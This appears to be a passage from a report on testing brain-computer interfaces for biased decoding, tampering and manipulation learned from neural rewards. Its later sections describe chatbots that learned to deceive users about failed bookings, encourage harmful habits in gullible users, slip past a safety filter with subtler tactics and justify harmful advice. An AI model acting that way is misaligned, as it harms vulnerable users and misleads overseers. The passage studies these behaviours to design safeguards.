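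Decoding agreement was less successful. Mihić Zidar and colleagues trained this decoder on the two other men, using the cursor task described earlier. It classified the cursor's jumps with 67 percent accuracy for one man and 64 percent for the other, and accuracy above about 56 percent was better than chance. When the men talked with an AI about sentences that ended in expected or unexpected words, the decoder's output fluctuated throughout and showed no clear response to the important words, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

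As of this study, nobody should assume that a chatbot can detect from EEG whether a user agrees with what it has just said. A company that claims its chatbot can do this should test the decoder on new people in real conversations and compare it with a predictor that uses only their words and tone of voice.

### Inner speech and a phrase to unlock it

Implants can reveal more than EEG, including mental activity that testers can't check against visible behaviour. Scientific American describes recordings from a blackjack player's posterior parietal cortex, where some neurons became active when the player decided whether to take another card. Speech implants raise a more immediate concern because they might pick up words the user is only thinking.

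*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. When they imagined saying words, the electrodes recorded a weaker version of the activity that occurred when they tried to speak. Three of them used a decoder that turned imagined sentences into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong. Two people also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and it got between 26 and 54 percent wrong.

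In those tests, participants deliberately imagined saying sentences shown on a screen. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could pick up private inner speech by asking two people to count coloured shapes, without telling them to count in words. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the counting went on. When participants were asked to think about something such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The decoder could therefore detect some simple verbal thoughts but not transcribe a person's private thinking.

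A decoder can pick up inner speech even if its developers didn't intend it to. One decoder trained only on attempts to speak decoded imagined sentences better than chance. Testers of a speech implant should therefore record volunteers while they count, read silently and remember lists, and check whether the device produces any words.

Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. One, for people who communicate by attempting to speak, was to train the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. They tested this only on existing recordings, where it prevented unwanted output without making the decoding of attempted speech less accurate. It works partly because average brain activity differs between attempting to speak and imagining it.

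For people who prefer to communicate through inner speech, the researchers used a phrase that unlocks the decoder. They wanted something long and unusual, and chose "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang" (The New York Times, 2025). In real-time tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether the phrase was present 98.75 percent of the time.

This figure combines two errors with very different consequences. If the system misses the phrase, the user has to repeat it, but a false detection could broadcast a private thought. If the system checked 1,000 stretches of inner speech a day and falsely unlocked in 1.25 percent of them, it would unlock by mistake about 12 times a day. The test was also so small that the true error rate could be nearly 7 percent. Testers should report the two errors separately and measure false unlocking over whole days of ordinary use. They should also check what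 the device records while it is locked, because it has to keep monitoring for the phrase.

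## Testing whether the output matches what the user intended

A speech implant that stays locked until its user wants to talk can still produce a sentence the user did not mean. Most speech BCIs combine the neural signal with a language model, which fills in whatever the signal leaves unclear. If the model tends to favor one answer, brand or tone when it fills these gaps, the user will appear to hold views that came partly from the software.

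To check whether a decoder's errors consistently favor one direction, testers can agree on messages with volunteers in advance, decode the brain recordings with several language models, and count the errors in each direction. Researchers already use parts of this procedure to test whether a decoder works. Using it to look for consistent bias appears to be new, so that step is a proposal.

### How a language model fills gaps in the signal

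*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a man with ALS used at home for more than 3,800 hours. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. While he tries to talk, a decoder estimates the probability of each English speech sound every 80 milliseconds. Language software turns these estimates into likely word sequences from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the candidate sentences, and the highest-scoring one appears on the screen.

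In its simplest form, the system chooses the sentence *w* that maximises

P(signal | *w*) × P(*w*)

The first term, the likelihood, is how probable the recorded signal would be if the user had tried to say *w*. The second, the prior, is the probability that the language model gives to *w* before it has any signal to go on. Engineers usually take logarithms and add a weight, *λ*:

score(*w*) = log P(signal | *w*) + *λ* log P(*w*)

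At *λ* = 0 the language model has no effect, and as *λ* grows it increasingly determines the result.

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, used a score of this kind to work out which words one volunteer had heard. The system had a vocabulary of 92 words and used five recordings per word of the magnetic fields outside the volunteer's head. Without a language model, it got 74 percent of words wrong. The error rate fell to 37 percent when the language model was given a weight of 0.5, then rose to 60 percent at a weight of 2, where the language model outweighed good evidence from the brain.

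The language model's prompt also affected the error rate, which was 55 percent with a generic prompt and 37 percent with one that described a patient communicating their needs. Jayalath and Parker Jones were measuring accuracy and did not check whether the output was biased in a particular direction. But their result means a manufacturer could change what users appear to say by rewriting the prompt, without changing the decoder.

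The best weight for the language model also depends on the strength of the brain signal. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) tested 13 trained musicians on two poems and found that decoding imagined speech, which gives weaker neural evidence, required more weight on the language model than decoding speech they listened to. A system tuned for accuracy will therefore tend to give the language model the most influence over the output of people with the weakest signals.

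### How a small change in the prior reverses an answer

Suppose a friend invites a user to dinner and the user tries to say "I can't come". The final "t" is faint, so the recording is only 1.5 times as probable under "can't" as under "can". If the language model rates the two sentences as equally likely, the system correctly displays "I can't come".

Suppose the developers switch to a language model trained on more agreeable conversations, which gives "I can come" a probability of 65 percent. The score for "can't" is now 1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525, and the score for "can" is 1 × 0.65 = 0.65, so the system accepts the invitation. The answer changes when the prior for "can" passes 60 percent, and the new model raised it from 55 to 65 percent.

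Raising the prior's weight, *λ*, can have the same effect. A prior of 57 percent for "can" makes it 1.33 times as probable as "can't", which is too little to outweigh the signal's evidence for "can't". At *λ* = 2 the system squares that ratio to get 1.76, which is enough to make it output "can".

| How strongly the signal favours "can't" | Prior for "can" that reverses the answer (*λ* = 1) |
|---|---|
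| 1.5 times | Above 60% |
| 4 times | Above 80% |
| 19 times | Above 95% |

Refusals are a sensible place to start testing because one short word can reverse their meaning. The 2026 review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists negation, names and unusual expressions as cases where the interface must keep a choice that is improbable but matters to the user.

### Checking that the output depends on the brain at all

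Some systems have produced fluent text while making little use of the brain signal. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, replaced EEG recordings with random noise and found that models could perform about as well. Earlier evaluations had also inflated scores by giving the model the correct preceding words each time it predicted the next one. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) reports that one model scored identically on brainwaves and noise, while another still wrote plausible sentences from noise.

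The clue can also be something other than language, such as how long each word lasts. Jayalath and Parker Jones examined an influential method that decoded all the words of a sentence together from overlapping stretches of recording. The overlap revealed the length of each word, which helps distinguish "the" from a longer word. The method identified 22.3 percent of words from real recordings and 22.0 percent from artificial signals that contained no brain activity.

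They removed this shortcut by decoding each word separately, then repeated the controls with the language model included.

| Input | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Real recordings and language model | 37% |
| Language model alone | 74% |
| Recordings matched to the wrong words, and language model | 88% |
| Noise and language model | 97% |

Testers should hope to see accuracy collapse like this without the right recording. The same control can also show which answers the language model favors by default. Testers could give a system noise 1,000 times after the question "Would you like to renew your plan?" and count the answers. Ideally, it would give none, or ask the user to try again. If it answers "yes" 700 times and "no" 50 times, the testers know it will lean toward "yes" when a real signal is weak.

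### The directional error test

The main test uses real attempts to communicate a message that the testers already know. Speech BCI researchers already do this in copy tasks, where the user tries to say a sentence shown on a screen. To test for bias in the output, testers need to choose the sentences more carefully and count mistakes differently.

1. Write pairs of messages that differ in one respect, such as accepting or refusing, naming one brand or another, or being polite or blunt. Match them for length and for how difficult they are to decode.
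2. Have volunteers attempt both messages in each pair equally often, in random order, and save the recordings.
3. Make degraded copies of the recordings by adding noise or removing channels in steps.
4. Decode every copy with the product's language model, with at least one other language model, and with *λ* set to zero.
5. Count the errors in each direction separately.

If *a* is the number of refusals that came out as acceptances and *b* the number of acceptances that came out as refusals, then

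lean = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

The lean is zero when the errors balance and 1 when every error turns a refusal into an acceptance. Testers should report it with the total number of errors, because a lean of 1 based on two errors means very little.

About 30 errors give an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-to-one imbalance at the usual 5 percent significance level. A system that gets 1 percent of messages wrong would need about 3,000 attempts to produce that many, which is a lot to ask of someone with paralysis. A system that gets 10 percent wrong would need about 300. Degrading the recordings to raise the error rate therefore makes the test practical, although only undegraded recordings show how often the errors would occur in ordinary use.

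Swapping the language model helps locate the cause. If "can't" still turns into "can" at *λ* = 0, the decoder is probably missing the faint "t". If the lean appears only with the product's language model, the model or its prompt is the cause. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* sets a precedent for the swap by comparing several language models in a speller that identifies letters from the brain's response to flashing characters, though its subject is performance.

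An improvement in accuracy can hide new mistakes. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, adding a simple language model raised the share of correct characters from 61.5 to 73.1 percent. A model that corrected 15 characters in every 100 and introduced errors in three or four that were already correct would produce about the same gain. Testers should examine these new errors, because there the language model replaced something the user had communicated successfully.

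A system that favours certain outputs is not always faulty. A prior that favours acceptance helps a user who accepts nine invitations in ten, but it will also make the system lean towards acceptance on a test with equal numbers of acceptances and refusals. Testers should compare the prior with the user's past messages, if the user agrees to share them. A prior that favours a brand the user rarely mentions is much harder to justify, especially if the brand's owner pays the manufacturer.

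Judging tone requires people, who could compare the intended and decoded messages without knowing which language model produced the decoded ones. The home system that Card and colleagues built has a profanity filter that the user can turn on or off. If he could not turn it off, the system would make him sound more polite than he meant to be when he wanted to swear, even if it decoded everything else correctly.

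### Why high average accuracy can hide a lean

The best published word error rates are low. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) reports 6.19 and 1.62 percent on two standard benchmarks. But word error rate counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the", and it doesn't measure whose interests an error serves.

Suppose volunteers attempt 200 acceptances and 200 refusals, and the system gets 392 of the 400 right. Its accuracy is 98 percent, and a tester who saw only that figure would have no reason to check whether the errors favor one answer. If all eight errors turn refusals into acceptances, the system misreports 4 percent of refusals and no acceptances. If each error were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that all eight would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8 percent.

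Even a better overall measure can miss a lean towards one answer. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) proposes comparing systems by how much information they convey about the words a user may want, because error rates depend on the vocabulary. This would make comparisons fairer, but information measures don't penalise the lean itself. In the example, a basic version of the calculation gives 0.88 bits per answer for the system whose errors all go one way, and 0.86 bits for one that makes four errors in each direction. The leaning system scores higher because the user intended every refusal it outputs.

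Results from daily life are also hard to interpret. In copy tasks, the man in the study by Card and colleagues reached more than 99 percent word accuracy when he vocalised and 96.5 percent when he mouthed the words silently. At home, he rated 53.3 percent of 183,060 sentences as completely correct and fixed another 12.9 percent himself. About a third still had at least one error. He often ran several sentences together, which made a completely correct result less likely.

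One sentence that the participant rated mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". It is fluent and grammatical, and nobody else could tell which words were wrong. Card and colleagues had no independent record of what he meant to say at home, so they relied on his ratings. Testers can use logs like these to judge how useful a device is, but they cannot calculate how far its output leans in one direction without knowing the intended messages.

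### Suggested replies and who wrote them

A language model has more freedom when it drafts the whole message. Bradford Smith, Neuralink's third patient, uses Grok to draft posts on X. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* quotes him as saying, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

That may be reasonable. Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024), in *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, define user agency as the reflection of the user's intention in what the system does. By that standard, a draft that expresses what Smith wanted to say preserves his agency, even if he composed none of it. But reading the draft may change what Smith wants to say, which makes it difficult to test whether the draft matches his original intention.

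Experiments with ordinary writers suggest that an AI's suggestions can change what people say. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study of more than 1,500 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. People who used a biased writing assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote without one to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias. They were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

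*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty while an assistant offered to complete their sentences with arguments for one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants' opinions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including those of people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of the participants given the assistant considered its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias before or after the writing task did not reduce the effect.

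The suggestions also had more influence than the same material shown as fixed text, which suggests that writing with the assistant was part of the cause. For a BCI, a log of accepted suggestions would therefore underestimate their influence, and an on-screen disclaimer would be a poor safeguard. The participants did not have implants. Users who need a lot of time and effort to produce each word might be influenced more, but they might also know their own views better than people answering a survey question.

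Testers should ask volunteers to record their reply before seeing any suggestions, using whatever method of communication they trust most. Testers can then compare that reply with the message the volunteer finally sends. Trials with people can separately examine whether volunteers feel like the author of that message.

Testers can do part of this work without volunteers. They can feed the system several hundred incoming messages, including invitations, sales offers and political questions, and check how often its suggested replies include a clear refusal and where in the list the refusal appears. They should also count the selections needed to send each reply. If agreeing takes one selection and refusing means spelling out 30 letters, the system favours agreement even when every suggestion is accurate and polite.

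### Tampering with the signal or the prior

An intruder could deliberately bias a system's output, and a robustness certificate of the kind described earlier may not reveal it. In Bindra's test, the neural network EEGNet sorted EEG recordings into four imagined movements. It was right 59 percent of the time without interference, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Deliberate disturbances reduced its accuracy to 54 percent at size *ε* = 0.05, 34 percent at *ε* = 0.25 and 3 percent at *ε* = 1.

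The last figure, 3 percent, is far below chance. Pure noise would lower accuracy only to chance, so the disturbance was steering the decoder to wrong answers. A manipulator would want to steer it towards one particular command, which Bindra did not try to do.

To guarantee a correct command, and not just a limited change in the output, the highest score must exceed the next by more than about √2*Kε*, where *K* is the limit on the decoder's sensitivity and *ε* is the size of the disturbance. No decisions met this condition at any disturbance size that Bindra tested. The method calculates *K* by multiplying the limits for each layer of the network, which greatly overestimates it. A tighter estimate might make certificates useful, but this remains untested for EEG decoders.

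Testers can ask a manufacturer what share of decisions its certificate guarantees, and at what size of disturbance. If the share is zero, the certificate provides no reassurance about commands. Decoders that aren't neural networks can have the same weakness. Two older kinds, which had no certificates, lost 24 and 33 points at *ε* = 0.25.

Other adversarial tests, which use the decoder's own calculations to find small changes to the signal that increase its error, support the same conclusion. *Breaking the Loop* (Kanthavel and Dhaya, 2025) applied them to several types of neural network, using public EEG datasets and simulated closed loops. The changes reduced accuracy and made the system's actions differ from what the user intended, while filters and attack detectors recovered part of the loss. Simulations like these usually give the attacker detailed knowledge of the decoder, so they indicate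 what is possible more than what is likely.

To test for manipulation, authorised testers should try to push the output towards a chosen answer and report the smallest disturbance that works. They should pay most attention to messages where the signal barely favours one option, as in the "can't" example. They should also check who can change the language model, its prompt, its vocabulary and *λ*, because an intruder who can edit the prompt can manipulate the output without knowing anything about brain signals.

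### Testing for drift as electrodes degrade

A system can become biased toward certain outputs without any change to its software. Suppose its language model gives "I can come" a prior probability of 75 percent. While the electrodes are new, the signal favours "can't" by 19 to one when the user means to refuse, so the system outputs the refusal. If scar tissue later reduces that ratio to 1.5 to one, the prior outweighs the signal and the system outputs "I can come" instead.

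Signals do not always fade quickly. Card and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the electrodes in each of the man's four arrays could still detect activity after 19 months. Their decoder also retrained itself in the background to keep up with slow changes. These results come from one person, though, and other implants may age differently.

The language model can hide the decline, because it guesses common sentences correctly even from a poor signal. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, warns of this masking and of bias towards common phrases, and recommends that benchmarks separate the neural evidence from the prior. Testers can do so by recording the override rate, the share of words in the final text that differ from the best guess at *λ* = 0. If accuracy stays level while this rate climbs from 5 to 20 percent, the language model is supplying more of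 the words attributed to the user.

Before release, testers can simulate ageing by removing channels and adding noise, repeating the directional error test as they go. Bindra's results suggest starting with small changes, because the mildest loss of channels reported cut EEGNet's accuracy by 16 points and changed 42 percent of its decoded commands. Bindra introduced these disturbances after the software had cleaned the signal, so testers of a finished device should introduce them before that step. They should also include recordings from old implants if they can get them.

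At each level, testers should also count how often the system guesses and how often it asks the user. Chen and colleagues propose that such systems show their confidence and ask for clarification when the signal is ambiguous. They acknowledge the objection that users would then have to supervise the software through a channel that lets them say very little. A reasonable compromise is to ask only when the two most likely outputs differ in a way that matters, such as "can" and "can't", and to accept small errors.

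Once the device is in use, testers rarely know what users intended, but they can still detect changes in the signal. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) uses the MINDFUL measure, which compares the statistical distributions of recordings and needs no labels for what the user meant. MINDFUL alone cannot show whether errors in the output have started to favor one direction, so a large change in the distribution would be a reason to repeat the directional error test with a short set of agreed messages.

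If a decoder's errors lean in one direction, retraining could make the lean worse. The home system learns from sentences the user marked as correct. Card and colleagues asked the man to be strict, even about plurals, and he estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button for fewer than 1 percent of sentences. A tired or less careful user might approve a sentence that was only nearly right, and the decoder would then learn to produce it from the same signal. Testers can simulate this by marking a small share of the errors in one direction as correct, retraining the decoder, and checking whether the lean has grown.

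## Testing whether training on brain signals teaches a system to manipulate

A decoder that retrains on carelessly approved sentences learns to repeat its mistakes. A system trained to raise a neural reward can learn to manipulate its user, which is worse. Testers can look for this before release by training copies of the system on simulated users, some of them easy to exploit, and comparing how the copies treat them.

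Researchers have run this kind of experiment with chatbots trained on simulated ratings, and the chatbots learned to exploit a small minority of users. Using simulated brain signals instead of ratings is still a proposal.

### Why a neural reward can teach manipulation

Training strengthens whatever raises the engagement score, so the loan tutor could at first leave out late-payment fees rarely and by accident, then do it more and more often. Suppose it starts by leaving them out in 1 percent of lessons, those lessons score a little higher, and each round of training doubles the odds of leaving them out. After ten rounds, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, and the tutor leaves out the fees in 91 percent of lessons.

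Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings face the same problem, but a neural reward could make it worse. A user can choose not to press a thumbs-up button, but a headset may record a reaction that the user would rather not reward. The signal can also arrive at every turn of the conversation, which gives training much more feedback. It may cover only a few seconds, so training would reward the student's immediate relief at skipping the fees and ignore the later cost of a bad loan. Noise is the main limit on these effects, because a system learns poorly from a decoder that is often wrong, and that includes learning to manipulate.

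### An image generator that stops when the decoder approves

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who cannot easily speak or type. The system keeps revising a picture until the user's EEG suggests satisfaction.

Ten people without disabilities supplied the training data. Each wore a 64-channel EEG cap and judged 130 generated images. For each image, they pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", then judged the same image again. The researchers discarded trials where the two answers differed. They trained decoders on two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude brain activity related to the movement. The best decoder, adapted from the brain foundation model LaBraM, was right 80.68 percent of the time.

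The finished system works as follows.

1. It generates an image from the user's prompt.
2. The user looks at the image, and the decoder estimates from the EEG how likely it is that they are satisfied.
3. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the system stops and returns the image.
4. Otherwise, a language model that can read images compares the picture with the original prompt and rewrites the prompt, and the generator tries again.

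After five rejections, the system returns its next image without checking it.

Five people rated the results from seven image generators. With GPT-4o's generator, they were satisfied with 65 percent of first images and 92 percent of final ones. With the weaker Stable Diffusion XL, the share rose from 3 to 28 percent. Zhang and colleagues based these figures on people's reports rather than the decoder's output, which is the right way to check a neural reward.

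However, they compared the final images only with the first ones, so the language model's rewriting might have improved them without any EEG. A fairer comparison would give another group the same number of rewrites with EEG signals taken from the wrong trials. The decoder may also be less accurate in ordinary use, because people are often undecided and, when someone cannot press a button, nothing marks which two seconds of EEG to decode.

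### How repeated tries select the decoder's mistakes

A decoder that is wrong a fifth of the time sounds tolerable until the system can keep trying. If it wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of unsatisfying images, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in *n* unsatisfying images is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Unsatisfying images checked | Chance of a wrong acceptance if *f* = 20% |
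|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

The 20 percent figure is an assumption, but it is close to what 80.68 percent accuracy implies if the decoder makes both kinds of error equally often. If the decoder misreads the same few people every time, those people will fare much worse than the table shows, and most users will fare better.

The decoder's acceptances are also less reliable when the generator produces fewer satisfying images. Suppose the decoder accepts 80 percent of satisfying images and 20 percent of the others. If half the images are satisfying, 80 percent of those it accepts will be too. If only 5 percent are satisfying, that share drops to 17 percent. With Stable Diffusion XL, people were dissatisfied with 72 percent of the final images. Testers should ask how many of those the decoder wrongly accepted and how many were final because the system ran out of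 tries.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, each mistake spoils only one picture because the models never learn from it. If developers retrained the generator on accepted images, every wrong acceptance would count as a success, and the generator would gradually learn to make images that the decoder wrongly reads as accepted.

### Robots and game agents trained on brain signals

Most experiments that train a system on neural signals use robots. When people see a robot make a mistake, their EEG often shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used these responses to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. The arm's reward at each step was

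reward = task reward + *α*(0.5 − *p*)

where *p* is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person perceived an error, and *α* sets the weight of the neural reward.

| Weight of the neural reward (*α*) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

A moderate neural reward seemed to help, while a large one made the arm perform worse than it did with no neural reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight amplified the noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious. Success rates varied by 32 to 45 percentage points around their averages, so the results don't reliably show which weight was best.

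A related thesis, Kim (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports that late in training the robot arm succeeded 39 percent of the time with a neural reward, 54 percent with a detailed hand-designed reward, and never with a reward based only on success and collisions. Here the largest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results, so testers cannot assume that a weight that worked well in one product will suit another.

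The thesis also used 1 − *p* in place of 0.5 − *p*. That version is never negative, so every extra step can add to the total. In a chatbot rewarded at every turn, it could encourage longer conversations, even after the user had got what they came for.

Blood-flow signals have given weaker results. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used near-infrared light to measure blood flow in the brains of 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot and two simple video games. They trained decoders to tell good play from bad, but did not yet train an agent on the decoders' output. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 67 percent, against 50 percent for chance. For people whose data the decoder had not trained on, the score ranged from 44 to 54 percent, so a neural reward based on such a decoder would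 be little better than random for a new customer.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), the same laboratory then trained a simulated robot with recordings from 21 people. It found that adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference, but adding it to the robot's Q-values, its estimates of how much future reward each action will bring, helped considerably. A developer could therefore say truthfully that a product has no neural reward even though brain signals shaped its training. Testers should ask about every point at which the signals enter training.

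None of these agents could have manipulated anyone, because the brain signals came from recordings, which the agents' actions couldn't change. In the EEG experiments, the people had watched a different robot. The results show that decoded signals can guide training, but not whether an agent would learn to influence the person supplying them.

Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, connected a learning agent to people. The agent chose which of eight points in the cycle of an EEG rhythm would trigger a magnetic pulse to the brain. The researchers rewarded it for producing larger hand muscle responses in some sessions and smaller ones in others. Over 400 trials, it came to favour different timings for the two goals.

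Half an hour later, the muscle responses were larger than at the start in both kinds of session, including those where the agent had been rewarded for shrinking them. The researchers suspect that the repeated pulses themselves strengthened the response. They did not test behaviour, so this was not manipulation, but it shows that the lasting effect on a person can be the opposite of the one the agent was rewarded for. Testers should therefore measure outcomes after a delay as well as during use.

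### The chatbots that targeted 2 percent of users

The closest evidence on learned manipulation comes from a chatbot study that used no brain signals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to please simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios before this training.

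Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if the user had pressed thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if the user had pressed thumbs down. They trained the chatbot towards the top group and away from the bottom group, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

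| Scenario | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as drug use or gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Hearing that a booking had worked, when the booking tool had failed out of sight | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |
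| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At this stage every simulated user was exploitable, meaning that harmful replies could earn a better rating. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so they made most of the therapy users reward good advice and left a minority exploitable. Background notes described the exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

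Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a small group could matter partly because only the top-rated sixteenth of conversations were used as good examples. If conversations with exploitable users earned the highest ratings, they could make up almost a third of those examples.

The chatbot also learned to target exploitable users without being told who was gullible. In another version, half the users were exploitable, and the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the exploitable users faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, possibly because its safety training had made it more careful with people described as gullible. When the researchers removed the colours too,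 it told users apart from the conversation itself, and behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with others.

A brain-reading system would have many more clues about the user. Deleting a label such as "anxious" from the user's profile would not help if the EEG embedding contained anything correlated with anxiety.

### Safeguards that missed the problem

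Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. They also had a stronger model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and learned a subtler tactic that the filter missed. It discouraged users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

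Public tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in therapy conversations, so a tester who relied on the scores would have approved a chatbot that encouraged drug use.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a dependable check either. When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

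The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many real people respond that way. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm, so the study provides little evidence about influence that builds up over months.

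Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result does not depend on one model. These models are small by the standards of late 2026. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

Two later papers study related questions in language models. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines misaligned behaviour that emerges when models compete for audiences, a situation closer to that of a company selling a product. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users of AI assistants. Testers still have to adapt these methods for brain-reading systems.

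### A test with planted vulnerable users

The adapted test needs to record the decoded state of each simulated user separately from how things turn out for them. For the loan tutor, each simulated student would have an engagement score and a later result, such as whether they can explain the late-payment fees. For most students, engagement stays steady when the tutor explains the fees clearly. For the exploitable ones, engagement rises when the tutor skips the fees, and they later choose a worse loan.

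Testers then train several copies of the tutor, changing only the reward.

| Reward used in training | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The student's later result | Shows how the tutor behaves without a neural reward |
| Later result plus a neural reward, at several weights | Shows whether harm grows with the weight |
| Neural reward alone | Shows the worst case |
| Later result plus neural rewards shuffled between students | Shows whether added noise alone changes the behaviour |

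Testers should repeat the training with different shares of exploitable students, such as none, 2 percent and 10 percent, and with several random starting points. They should also vary, between runs, the clue that identifies these students. It could be a note in the profile, a pattern in the simulated EEG, or something irrelevant like a favourite colour.

After training, testers give each copy matched pairs of students who ask for the same lesson and differ only in the clue. The result to report is

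targeting gap = harm rate with exploitable students − harm rate with other students

An ordinary audit can miss a large gap between how the tutor treats exploitable students and how it treats others. Suppose 2 percent of students are exploitable, and the tutor leaves out the fees in half of their lessons and in 1 percent of everyone else's. In 1,000 lessons chosen at random, it would leave them out about 20 times, which looks like occasional error. In 500 matched pairs, it would leave them out about 250 times with exploitable students and five times with the others, a gap of 49 percentage points.

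Testers should also run the same pairs on the tutor from before training, since it may already have treated the groups differently. Where they can, they should count the harm directly. Checking whether a lesson mentioned the fees is more reliable than asking another language model whether it was manipulative, because the models Williams and colleagues used as judges had difficulty detecting subtle steering.

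An outside tester will need the company to provide the training prompts, the rewards and a way to rerun the training, because learned targeting may show up only in situations like those used in training. With access only to the finished product, the tester can still try matched pairs but has to guess which clues matter.

### How far to trust simulated brain responses

The simplest simulated signal is the user's true state with errors added. For example, the simulator sets whether a student is engaged, and the signal is correct 80 percent of the time. This method is crude, but testers can control it. Replayed recordings contain realistic noise, but they are unsuitable here because they do not react to what the system does. A model that predicts a person's brain response to each new message would react, but a system trained against it might learn to exploit the model's mistakes instead of human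 weaknesses.

Real signals also change in ways that a simulator can fail to reproduce. Humaidan and colleagues brought some people back for a second session with the same goal, and the agent never settled on the same timing for any of them in both sessions. Either the best timing had changed or the agent had not learned it reliably. Tests on a simulator built from one day's recordings would not reveal either problem.

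Testers can address some of this uncertainty by varying the simulator. In their robot experiment, Santaniello and colleagues flipped the decoder's answers with increasing probability and found that the brain signal helped less. The same method would show how accurate a decoder has to be before a tutor learns to target anyone. If targeting appears only at 95 percent accuracy and the product's decoder is 65 percent accurate on new people, the immediate risk is lower. Testers should also vary the delay, since blood-flow signals lag by about five to seven seconds and the system could credit the wrong message.

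The decoded score may also differ from the user's own judgement. Santaniello and colleagues labelled their recordings by how closely the robot's actions matched those of a well-trained program, and they acknowledge that participants may have judged the actions differently. If a simulator is built on the assumption that the score reflects what the user thinks, it may leave out the error that a system would exploit.

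These weaknesses matter more when no copy learns to exploit the simulated users, because the simulator may lack a vulnerability that real people have. This result justifies moving on to careful trials with people, but it cannot replace them. If a copy does learn to exploit simulated users across a wide range of assumptions, the developers have good reason to change the training, because the method has proved able to find such strategies.

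### Penalising changes in what people want

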